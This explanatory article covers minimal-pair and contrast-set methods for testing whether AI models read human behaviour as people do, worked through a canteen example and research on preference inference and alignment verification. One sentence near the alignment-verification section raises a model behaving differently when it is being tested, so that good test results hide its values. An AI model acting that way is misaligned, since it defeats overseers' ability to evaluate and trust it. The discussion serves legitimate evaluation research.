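# Minimal-pair and counterfactual tests of whether AI reads behaviour as people do

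## What a minimal-pair test of interpretation is

A minimal-pair test of interpretation checks whether an AI model draws the same conclusions from a person's behaviour as other people do. The tester describes something a person did, changes one detail of the description, and shows both versions to the model and to a group of people. Only some details affect what the behaviour reveals about the person. If the model's conclusion changes when people's conclusions change, and otherwise stays the same, the model reads the behaviour as people do, at least in that case. Linguists used minimal pairs long before anyone tested AI with them, and researchers have since applied the method to conclusions about preference, belief, intention and blame.

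### The canteen example

Maya goes to a canteen that serves two dishes, soup and curry. She takes the soup. An observer might conclude that Maya prefers soup, but changing one sentence about the circumstances can change whether that conclusion is sensible.

| Version | Detail | Does "Maya prefers soup" follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Curry also available | Both dishes are on the counter, Maya sees both, and the soup comes in a white bowl | Yes |
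| Only soup left | The curry ran out before Maya arrived | No |
| Maya unaware of the curry | The curry is there, but Maya does not know it | No |
| Manager's instruction | Maya's manager told her to take soup | No, or only weakly |
| Blue bowl | Both dishes are on the counter, Maya sees both, and the soup comes in a blue bowl | Yes |

When both dishes are available, Maya gives up the curry to have the soup, so her choice is informative about which she prefers. Once the curry has run out, her only alternative to soup is to skip lunch. Choosing soup still suggests that she would rather eat it than go hungry, but it does not rank soup against curry. Her option set, meaning the alternatives open to her when she chooses, no longer includes curry. Her choice is equally uninformative about that ranking if the curry is in the canteen but she doesn't know about it, because she can't weigh it against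 the soup. The manager's instruction leaves the curry available and Maya aware of it, but the instruction is enough to explain why she chooses soup, whichever dish she prefers.

None of this shows that Maya prefers curry. The sensible answer is now "there is no way to tell", so a model that changes its answer from "prefers soup" to "prefers curry" has also misread the scene.

The original and the version with only soup left form a constraint contrast, a pair in which the person has alternatives in one version and none, or only ones with serious drawbacks, in the other. The original forms an ignorance contrast with the version in which Maya does not know about the curry, and a coercion contrast with the version that includes the manager's instruction.

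Infants respond differently depending on whether a person had a choice of objects. Song, Baillargeon and Fisher (2014), in *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*, describe an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a woman repeatedly reach for a teddy bear with a ball beside it. When she later reached for the ball, the infants looked longer, as if this were unexpected. In experiments where the first phase offered only one object, infants later looked about equally long whichever object the person took. This fits the canteen logic, although *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* lists other explanations, including that the infants never saw the reach for a lone object as aimed at a goal.

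The same logic matters for an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. The system has to assume which alternatives each person had, and if it assumes wrongly, it infers the wrong preference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the most extreme cases, such an error pushes the robot towards the opposite of what the person wants.

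### Readings, pairs and changes

A reading is the conclusion a human or model draws from behaviour about someone's preference, belief, intention or blame. Both "Maya prefers soup" and "there is no way to tell what Maya prefers" are readings.

A minimal pair is two descriptions of behaviour that differ in one small detail. The term comes from the study of speech sounds, where it means two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat". Such a pair shows that the language treats the two sounds as distinct. Researchers test language models on grammar with pairs of sentences, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) explains that a model earns credit if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

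Pairs about behaviour differ slightly from grammar pairs, in which two sentences compete and one is wrong. Both descriptions of Maya are acceptable, and each has its own sensible reading. The test is whether the model interprets each one accordingly.

A deciding change is a small change that should alter the reading, such as the empty curry tray or the manager's instruction. A neutral change is a change of similar size that should leave the reading as it was, such as the blue bowl. A test needs both kinds. A model that always answers that people prefer whatever they take will get the blue bowl right, and neutral changes alone would never expose it. A model that drops its first answer whenever anything in the text changes will get the empty tray right but the blue bowl wrong.

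### Contrast sets

One edit tests one detail. To test several details of the same scene, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) extended the minimal pair to a set in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They proposed that the experts who build a test should also edit some of its items in small ways that typically change the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Maya's five lunches are a contrast set, with one original, three versions with deciding changes and one with a neutral change.

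We can think of every possible test item as a point on a map, with similar items close together. The correct answers divide the map into regions, and the borders between these regions are the true decision boundary. A model's answers also divide the map, but its borders may be in different places. Ordinary test items are scattered and often far from any border, so a model can get most of them right even if its borders are badly placed. A contrast set groups its items around one item, close to where the correct answer changes, to test whether the model's answer changes there too.

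Gardner and colleagues also state this formally. For an item x, a distance measure d and a small number ε, the local decision boundary around x is the set of all pairs (x′, y′) for which d(x, x′) < ε, where y′ is the correct answer to x′. A contrast set is any sample from that set, usually chosen so that y′ differs from y, the correct answer to x. A model is consistent on the contrast set only if it answers every member correctly, which for a minimal pair means getting both items right.

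No one has a satisfactory ruler for the distance between two stories, so in practice expert judgment takes the place of d. The edits by Gardner and colleagues show what that looks like:

- In a task about arguments, the claim that schools should require uniforms became the claim that they should ban them. An argument about social division that had counted against the claim now counted for it.
- In a task about pictures, a true sentence about two dogs became false when the editor wrote "three" for "two".
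- In a task about sentence structure, the model case was "We ate spaghetti with forks" beside "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The forks belong with the eating and the meatballs with the spaghetti.

The editors worked without looking at any model's answers. If they had selected edits that one system got wrong, the test would have reflected that system's quirks rather than the task. The models they tried still scored lower on the edited items than on the originals.

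A wrong answer on a contrast set shows that the model's border is misplaced near that item, but a full set of right answers does not show that the border is right everywhere nearby, because no editor can write every possible variation. A model could interpret all five of Maya's lunches correctly and still misread a version where the curry is on the counter but costs four times as much.

### The difference from adversarial examples

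Contrast sets are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which also involve small edits and failing models. An adversarial example usually means an input altered so that the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. Gardner and colleagues call this almost the methodological opposite of a contrast set, whose edits typically change the correct answer. If making Maya's bowl blue led a model to conclude that she dislikes soup, the blue-bowl version would be an adversarial example.

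*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two opposite failures. Here f(x) is the model's answer to an input x, O(x) is the correct answer as human labellers would give it, and x* is a slightly altered version of an input that the model had answered correctly.

- Excessive sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x). The model's answer changes and should not have.
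- Excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x). The model's answer should have changed and did not.

Neutral changes catch excessive sensitivity, and deciding changes catch excessive invariance.

Fixing one failure can make the other worse. Tramèr and colleagues studied images of handwritten digits, in which altering 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One model came with a mathematical guarantee: for 87% of the test images, no alteration below a set size could change its correct answer. The researchers then made alterations within that limit that did change which digit people saw, some with a program and some by hand. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee covered all small changes, including those that changed the digit. The same definitions apply to the canteen example, where a developer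 who tested a model only on blue bowls could make the same mistake.

### The human reference

In this kind of test, people's recorded judgments determine which reading of each version is correct. The tester compares the model's reading with these judgments, which are called the human reference.

This step is needed even though the author of a pair usually thinks the intended answer is obvious. Tang and Qu looked at two sets of grammar pairs for which every individual human judgment was public. In 19 of 348 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 of 1,693 Quebec French pairs (6.6%), at most half the judges chose the sentence that was meant to be acceptable. Such a pair need not be faulty, as the judges may speak a different dialect from the author. But a model that "fails" it may be choosing the same sentence as many of the judges.

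Language models are poor substitutes for human judges. When Tang and Qu had three models choose between the sentences, the models caught between 9% and 20% of the disputed English pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. These rates are rough because there were only 19 such pairs. A firmer and more worrying result is that, among pairs that people supported, ten smaller open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those a checking model had rejected than on those it had accepted. Using a model to clean the test therefore removes items that are clear to people but hard for models, which are the useful items in a test of interpretation.

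The tester also can't assume that people answer every edited item perfectly. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) discuss stories about mistaken beliefs in which a small edit makes the mistake impossible, for example by making an opaque bag transparent. In an experiment they cite, people also did worse on the edited stories, though not as badly as the models. Many researchers had assumed that people would cope with such edits. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring human answers wherever possible. Gardner and colleagues did something close to this for four of their ten contrast-set collections, by answering items that other members of the team had edited. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, so the edits had not made the questions much harder for people on those tasks.

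### What people conclude and what is true

Minimal-pair tests of interpretation compare what people conclude about Maya with what a model concludes about her. Both conclusions can differ from each other and from what is true of Maya, but the tests mostly leave the truth aside because it usually can't be checked. Maya exists only in a few sentences, so unless the author says what she likes, there is no further fact to find. Even with a real person, the preference behind an act can seldom be observed.

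People can misread evidence about others in systematic ways. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 students an essay for or against Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Some saw an exam question that let the writer choose a side, and others saw one that dictated the side. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). When the writer had been free to choose, the average estimates were 59.6 for the favourable essay and 17.4 for the hostile one. When the question had dictated the side, they were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap between the two essays halved, which suggests that the students did allow for the instruction, but their estimates still differed by about 21 points depending on which side the writer had been told to take. Jones and Harris wondered whether some students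 had missed the instruction or doubted the story, and ran further experiments, in which the tendency persisted.

A strict reasoner might say that soup taken on the manager's orders reveals nothing about Maya's taste. If ordinary observers still lean towards "she probably likes soup", the human reference will reflect that, and the test will record the strict reasoner as departing from it, even though the reasoner may be right about Maya.

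People also sometimes disagree with each other. In the 1967 experiment, estimates for the favourable essay written to order varied far more than those in any other condition, because some students based their estimates on the essay and others on the instruction. A single "correct" reading of such a case leaves out much of what the judges said.

A model can also interpret behaviour as people do and still be wrong about how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that models' inferences from other people's choices closely tracked human inferences, but that the same models predicted more rational choices than people make.

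A model can reach the same conclusion as people without reaching it in the same way. Hu and colleagues compare a machine that multiplies with one that looks products up in a stored table. For any product in the table, their answers are identical. Minimal pairs also record only answers, but they can expose some shortcuts. The rule "people prefer what they take" gives the human answer when both dishes are on the counter and the wrong one when the curry has run out. A failure doesn't always mean the model is bad at reading minds, because an edit can also require unrelated knowledge. For example, a model may misjudge the transparent bag because it doesn't recognise that people can see through the plastic.

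## Why agreement on ordinary cases leaves the reading of behaviour open

Maya's canteen has both soup and curry on most days, so an observer who believes that people prefer whatever they take will usually read her lunches correctly. That observer would score highly on a test made up of ordinary lunches. A tester can use a simple mathematical model of choice to work out how little that score shows, and how a single pair of lunches reveals the observer's mistaken belief.

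### From values to choices and back

The noisy-rational model is the assumption that people choose options of higher value more often, but not always. Its usual form gives the probability of each choice:

P(option) = exp(value of the option) / sum of exp(value) over the option set

Here exp(v) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power v. If soup is worth 2 to Maya and curry is worth 0, the formula turns these values into 7.39 for soup and 1 for curry, so she takes soup with probability 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 and curry with probability 0.12. Only the gap between the values matters, so adding 10 to both would leave these probabilities the same.

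Many researchers also multiply each value by a number β, which represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. The canteen example sets β to 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another property, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If the canteen adds a salad, Maya takes soup and curry less often, but she is still 7.39 times as likely to take soup as curry.

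Maya's choices can look noisy even if she makes no mistakes, because an observer usually sees only some of what makes a dish attractive. If the hidden part varies at random in a particular way, a person who always takes her favourite will seem to the observer to follow the formula. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives this justification and uses such a model to explain how young children work out what other people like. The justification comes from economics, where researchers have used these models to predict which cars and refrigerators people buy. The formula is also the standard assumption when developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

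An observer has the opposite problem from the one the formula solves. She sees the choice and wants to know the values. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

P(values given the choice) = P(choice given the values) × P(values) / P(choice)

Suppose the observer thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Either soup is worth 2 to Maya and curry 0, or soup is worth 0 and curry 2. Both dishes are on the counter, and Maya takes soup. She would do this with probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second, so the probability that she prefers soup rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If soup were the only dish left, she would take it with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the probability that she prefers soup would stay at 0.50.

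| Situation in which Maya takes soup | Chance of this if she prefers soup | Chance of this if she prefers curry | Probability that she prefers soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dishes available | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Only soup left | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Maya unaware of the curry | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Manager's instruction | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the assumed penalty for disobeying the manager lowers the value of curry by 4. Even a curry lover then usually takes soup, so her obedience reveals very little. The small rise to 0.53 matches the common-sense answer, "no, or only weakly".

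All of this depends on the observer getting the option set right. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use the same formula to interpret many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrating a task to switching a robot off. They warn that the observer often has to guess the option set and may guess wrong, as the robot did with the peanut shopper.

Even when only soup is left, interpreting Maya's choice requires an assumption about her options, because she could have skipped lunch. If skipping lunch is worth −3 to her whichever dish she prefers, taking the last soup raises the probability that she prefers soup to 0.51. Lucas and colleagues met a similar difficulty when their model predicted that children would learn nothing about a puppet's tastes from seeing it take toys from a box with only one kind of toy. The children leaned slightly towards that toy, though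 not by more than chance could explain. The model matched them better once the researchers included the option of the puppet doing something else.

### What fifty random lunches miss

Two hypothetical observers, Ana and Ben, infer whether Maya prefers soup or curry from the dish she takes. Ana checks which dishes were available, while Ben always assumes that both were. When Maya takes soup and curry is also available, both observers put the probability that she prefers soup at 0.88. When she takes soup and it is the only dish left, Ana puts the probability at 0.50, while Ben still puts it at 0.88.

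Suppose that at 5% of lunches only one dish is left. Ana and Ben then agree on the other 95%. If a tester picks 50 lunches at random, the probability that both dishes were available at all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The tester would then have no evidence that Ana and Ben differ.

The sample will usually include two or three lunches with one dish left, but the tester may still not notice anything, because Ben scores about 95% and the other 5% is easy to blame on unclear items. In the English grammar pairs that Tang and Qu examined, people failed to support the intended answer about 5% of the time. Rarer constraints are even harder to catch. If one dish is left at only 1% of lunches, there is a 61% chance that 50 random cases include no such lunch, and the tester needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

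A single constraint contrast does better than all of these. When the curry is gone, Ana's answer drops from 0.88 to 0.50, while Ben's stays the same. Because nothing else has changed, the tester also learns why Ben is wrong. A lunch with only soup left, tested on its own, would not show this, since Ben might have had another reason to think Maya likes soup.

Random cases are still the way to find out how often Ben's mistake matters. In this canteen it matters at one lunch in twenty, which someone might reasonably accept. But that rate depends on the canteen as much as on Ben. On a hospital ward where most patients eat whatever the kitchen sends up, Ben would be wrong most of the time using the same method.

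### Trained models that score alike and answer differently

Real models can differ in the same way as the fictional Ana and Ben. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but between 0% and 66.2% on items in which the subject and object swap places. One such item might pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctor", which does not follow from it.

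D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. Testing a model on such examples shows only that it is one of these models. Which one the developer gets can depend on chance, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting state.

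D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the length of the illness in days. A transmission rate of 0.5 with a five-day illness gives 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a ten-day illness. A forecaster can't tell from the early case counts which pair of values is right. In the paper's simulation, two forecasts that fitted the early counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

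This problem differs from the more familiar one of models learning bad habits from bad data. In the BERT example, sentences that share most of their words do tend to follow from one another in the training data, so a model can do well by counting shared words. But if the data alone caused this habit, every copy should have acquired it to about the same degree. The copies varied widely, so the data did not determine how much a model would rely on shared words.

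D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 100 copies of BERT and 12 special tests. On nine of them, the rank correlation with ordinary accuracy was below 0.2, where 1 means that both tests rank the copies in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which copies would do well on the special tests. Most of the special tests also correlated weakly with each other. If the same holds for reading behaviour, a model that passes a constraint contrast may still fail an ignorance contrast, so a tester has to check both.

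Their advice includes what they call contrastive evaluation, which tests a model on matched items much as contrast sets do. They also conclude that a result on a special test describes one trained copy of a model, not its design. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to test it again. BERT is very small by current standards, and judging sentences is different from judging people, so we can infer little from the size of these gaps about how current models read behaviour. The same reasoning still applies to any model that developers select by its score on ordinary cases.

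### The smallest test that separates good from bad

Many possible observers would give the same answers on ordinary cases, so a tester needs questions on which they differ, preferably only a few. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for robots in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a short set of questions, like a driving test, that any robot could take and only robots with the right values would pass. Their test examines what a robot values, whereas a minimal-pair test examines how a model reads other people's behaviour, but the problem of choosing questions is much the same.

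Their definition starts from a reward function R, which scores every situation by how much the human likes it. A robot's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. From a situation s, let V*(s) be the highest total score that any policy could expect, and let V^π(s) be the total that the robot's own policy can expect. The robot counts as aligned if V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every situation, where ε is the shortfall that the human will tolerate. The best test is the one with the fewest questions that keeps two error rates within limits set beforehand:

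- A robot that is not aligned passes with probability at most δ_fpr (the false positive rate).
- A robot that is aligned fails with probability at most δ_fnr (the false negative rate).

The minimum length of the test depends on which robots might be tested. If Ana and Ben were the only possible observers, one pair would be enough.

The method uses geometry to handle many robots at once. Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose Maya cares about whether a dish is soup, with weight w₁, and what it costs, with weight w₂. Curry always costs £3, while soup costs £4, £5, £6 or £7 depending on the day. Maya takes soup at £4 and £5, and curry when soup costs £6 or £7. Her choice at £5 means w₁ + 2w₂ > 0, because soup then costs £2 more than curry. Her choice at £6 means w₁ + 3w₂ < 0. If every possible pair of weights is a point on a sheet of paper, each of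 these conditions rules out the points on one side of a straight line.

The two lines bound a narrow wedge of weights. Inside it, w₂ is negative, so price counts against a dish, and being soup is worth between £2 and £3. Any robot with weights in this wedge will also choose as Maya does at £4 and £7, so a tester can drop those questions. The remaining two questions are a minimal pair. They offer the same choice with soup at £5 and at £6, and Maya's answer changes between those prices.

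Brown and colleagues use a computer to find and remove redundant questions in the same way. In one of their examples, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal worth +50, losing 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets their assumptions. One checks whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and the other whether it prefers walking on land to walking in water. In a driving simulation, they collected 100 preferences from a simulated person and reduced them to a six-question test that classified every robot correctly. A small pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time, which suggests that the method is much less accurate when real people supply the preferences.

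The short tests depend on two strong assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always takes the best action according to some reward function, and that function must use the same features as the human's. A robot whose reward function also depends on the colour of the bowl could pass both price questions and still choose wrongly when the canteen changes its crockery. Nobody has a complete list of the features a model might respond to, which is one reason to include neutral changes in a test of interpretation.

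Brown and colleagues prove that, unless a robot is assumed to be rational, observing its behaviour on any finite number of questions cannot verify exact alignment. A robot that acts partly at random might happen to do the right thing every time. If it is right 95% of the time, it passes a 50-question test with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. A robot or model might also behave differently when it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system adapts to the test, good behaviour on a finite set of questions does not establish which values lie behind it.

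### Why no set of pairs can prove what Maya wants

Minimal pairs can distinguish Ana from Ben because the two draw different conclusions. Working out what Maya wants is harder, even for an observer who knew what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. Here are three that fit Maya, with their idea adapted to the noisy choices of the canteen example:

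| Explanation | Value of soup | Value of curry | How she chooses | Chance of soup with both available | Chance of soup when it is all that is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Maya | 2 | 0 | Favours higher values | 0.88 | 1 |
| Anti-rational Maya | −2 | 0 | Favours lower values | 0.88 | 1 |
| Indifferent Maya | 0 | 0 | Follows a habit that happens to favour soup | 0.88 | 1 |

The anti-rational Maya dislikes soup and tends to choose what she likes least, so the two reversals cancel out. This holds for every option set, and a tester who adds a salad, hides the curry or brings in the manager will see the same behaviour from her as from the rational Maya. The indifferent Maya wants nothing in particular and has a rule for each situation. Any reward function will fit Maya's behaviour, provided that the planner ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway.

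Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour the first explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning a rational Maya into an anti-rational one takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length. The indifferent Maya's program is also short, because it contains her behaviour and almost nothing else. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person is probably longer, since it has to specify all her biases and how strong each one is.

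The last step is the weakest. It is offered as a conjecture, and a realistic account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate what a person does, because her behaviour does come from her wants and habits of thought. The same argument would also count against physics, where "nothing at first, and then this exact list of events" fits every observation ever made. But this objection doesn't solve the problem of the two minus signs. Choosing the simpler program would mean deciding whether Maya likes or dislikes soup from a difference of a few symbols, and which program is shorter could depend on the programming language.

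The observer does not know the planner. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) argues that a planner and a reward function together contain more information than the behaviour they produce, so nobody can recover both from the behaviour alone. If the observer already knows how Maya's choices depend on her wants, she can work backwards to the wants. Ana did this to get 0.88, but she assumed from the start that Maya tends to choose what she values. She could not have learned this tendency from watching Maya's lunches.

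Even a nearly correct assumption about how people choose may not be enough to infer what they want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what an observer can safely infer from a series of choices over time. If the person follows the noisy-rational model exactly, the observer can learn enough about her reward function to rank behaviour correctly in the same environment, even with the wrong value of β. For example, an observer who sees Maya take soup 88% of the time infers a reward gap of 2 between the dishes if he assumes β is 1, and a gap of 1 if he assumes β is 2, but he ranks soup first either way.

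Other small errors are more dangerous, such as errors about how the environment responds to a person's actions or how much less she values later rewards. If Maya takes soup because the curry will be another ten minutes, an observer who underestimates her impatience will think she prefers soup. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small such an error is, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. Their results describe the worst case and do not show that typical inferences go this badly wrong.

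People still judge each other's wants constantly, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For example, hardly anyone seriously considers that Maya might hate soup and always pick what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs normative assumptions, and argue that people can't have got them from observation alone.

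The human reference records the conclusions that people reach using these assumptions. When a model gives the human reading on both halves of a pair, this is evidence that the model treats that detail of the scene as people do. The agreement does not prove that Maya prefers soup, because the anti-rational Maya would also have taken the soup in both versions.

The assumptions people use to interpret behaviour also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and other work in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If a tester asks only Americans about Maya's lunch, a model whose answers differ from theirs may still match how people in India would read her behaviour.

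## How a pair is built and scored

To catch an observer like Ben, who always assumes that both dishes were available, a tester needs two lunch stories that differ only in which dishes were available. Such pairs are hard to write because a small edit can also change a story's tone, lengthen it or add a word that gives the answer away, and a model may respond to any of these changes. Scoring also needs care, because a model can get half the items right by guessing or by giving the same answer every time.

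### Writing the two versions

The tester first states the conclusion to be tested, which should be a single claim, such as "Maya prefers soup to curry". "Maya chose freely and dislikes curry" contains two claims, and a model might be right about one and wrong about the other. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) broke conclusions into their smallest claims and tested six models on the parts as well as the whole. GPT-4o-mini judged slightly more whole conclusions correctly than GPT-4o did (89.8% against 88.5%), but its answers about the parts were less often consistent with its answer about the whole (84.0% against 87.9%).

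Next, the tester identifies the one fact the conclusion depends on, which in this example is that Maya could have had curry. Gardner and colleagues advise listing such facts before editing anything and labelling each edit with the fact it changes, so that the scores show where a model goes wrong. In their test on the order of events, the model got 66.5% of items right when the edit changed the order in which the text mentioned the events, and 60.0% when it changed a linking word such as "before".

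The edit should then change only that fact. Psychologists who study blame often manage this by giving every story the same slots. In an example from *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, Matilda sees a child about to dive into the shallow end of a pool. One slot holds what she believes about the depth of the water, and another holds what happens to the child. Varying the two independently produces four versions of the story. A brain-stimulation experiment, *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, also kept many background details fixed. Both characters had the same gender and equally common names, and the harm was always a physical injury caused by an action.

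Here is a flawed pair about Maya:

- "Maya looks over the soup and the curry and takes the soup."
- "Unfortunately, the curry has run out, so Maya has to settle for the soup."

The second version does remove the curry, but "unfortunately" and "settle for" also suggest that Maya wanted it. A sensible reader might now conclude that she prefers curry, when the intended answer is that there is no way to tell. "Has to" is a cue phrase, which a model could link with constraint without working out what Maya's options were. A repaired set looks like this:

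| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | At the canteen, Maya sees a full curry tray and a full coat rack. She takes the soup. |
| Deciding change | At the canteen, Maya sees an empty curry tray and a full coat rack. She takes the soup. |
| Neutral change | At the canteen, Maya sees a full curry tray and an empty coat rack. She takes the soup. |

Both edits replace "a full" with "an empty", so they match in length, tone and vocabulary. A model that reacts to the word "empty" regardless of what is empty will change its answer both times. The neutral edit uses a coat rack rather than a water jug, since an empty jug might make a reader think that Maya took the soup because she was thirsty.

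Length affects models' answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded mathematics and general-knowledge questions for eight fairly small open models. Rewordings of about the original length turned 19.6% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 28.9% for shorter rewordings and 34.7% for those more than twice as long. Language models, not people, checked that the rewordings kept the original answer, so some of the lost answers may reflect faulty rewordings. If a tester's deciding changes were long and the neutral ones short, length alone could make the model look responsive to the deciding fact.

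In half of the pairs, the tester should reverse the direction of the change. If "empty" always meant that there was no way to tell, a model could learn to answer from that word alone. Another pair might give Maya a lunch form with a box where her manager can order her to take a particular dish. If the box is empty, she chose freely, so her choice of soup is informative. The tester should also swap the dishes and the order of the answer options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

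Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their tasks, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items. Edits to sentence structure took 15 minutes each. Software can help make edits that keep the answer the same, but edits that change the answer are harder to automate, because a program that can identify them can usually do the task itself.

### Asking people about each version

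The tester now needs human judgments on every version, including the neutral one, and has to decide whether the same people should see both halves of a pair. That choice can change the result. *Moral luck in investment contexts* reports that Kneer and Machery asked people about actions that differed only in whether they turned out well. Most people who saw both versions judged them morally equivalent. When separate groups each judged one version, the outcome affected their judgments.

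Showing each version to a separate group reveals what people conclude from a single case, which is usually what a tester wants to compare with a model's reading. The model should then also see each version in a fresh conversation. Testers who have only one group can at least hide the comparison. *When the killing has been done* scattered its four key stories among other dilemmas, because showing them in a row would have made the contrasts obvious.

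A handful of judges is enough to establish the majority view on a clear item, but not to identify which items people dispute. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports that in BLiMP, the English grammar test, the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the checked pairs, while individual judges agreed with it only 88.6% of the time. Tang and Qu split the judges of each BLiMP pair at random into two halves and compared how strongly each half supported the intended answer. The rank correlation between the halves was only 0.54, even with about 20 judges per pair.

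Adding a few judges mainly reduces false alarms. When Tang and Qu used one English judge to flag bad pairs, the remaining judges also rejected 16% of the flagged pairs. With a panel of five, this rose to 32%, but the panel caught no more of the disputed pairs than the single judge did.

### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. Suppose the two possible answers are "prefers soup" and "no way to tell", and each is correct for one version of every pair. A model that guesses at random gets 50% of the versions right on average, but only 25% of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5). A model that always gives the same answer also gets 50% of the versions right, but none of the pairs.

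Item accuracy does not determine pair accuracy. If a model gets 80% of the items in 100 pairs right, it makes 40 mistakes in 200 answers. If each mistake falls in a different pair, 40 pairs fail and pair accuracy is 60%. If the mistakes come two to a pair, only 20 pairs fail and pair accuracy is 80%. If the mistakes are independent, pair accuracy is about 64%. In general, if item accuracy is a, and a is at least one half, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to a.

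Gardner and colleagues tested a sentence parser that had scored 95.7% on a standard parsing test. It placed the edited phrase correctly in 46.0% of the edited sentences, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. So in most of the pairs where it got the edited sentence right, it must have got the original wrong. Gardner and colleagues explain that the parser nearly always kept the same answer, whatever the phrase meant.

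For larger contrast sets, the same measure is called contrast consistency, and it falls as sets grow. A model that gets each item right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get both members of a pair right 64% of the time but all five of Maya's lunches right only 33% of the time. Scores from sets of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

People's pair accuracy would be a useful benchmark, but the tester cannot calculate it exactly if a different group judges each version. If 80% of one group give the intended reading of the first version and 80% of another group give the intended reading of the second, then between 60% and 80% of people would get both right. To narrow this range, the tester would have to show both versions to the same people, perhaps some weeks apart.

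### Flip rates

Pair accuracy does not show why a model failed, and on deciding changes alone it can reward a bad strategy. A tester can find out more by counting flips, which are cases where the model's answer changes between the two versions. The flip rate after deciding changes, D, should be high. The flip rate after neutral changes, N, should be low. With two possible answers, some simple strategies give these results:

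| Strategy | Pair accuracy on deciding changes | D | N | D − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 25% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reads originals correctly, then flips after any edit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reads every version as people do | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

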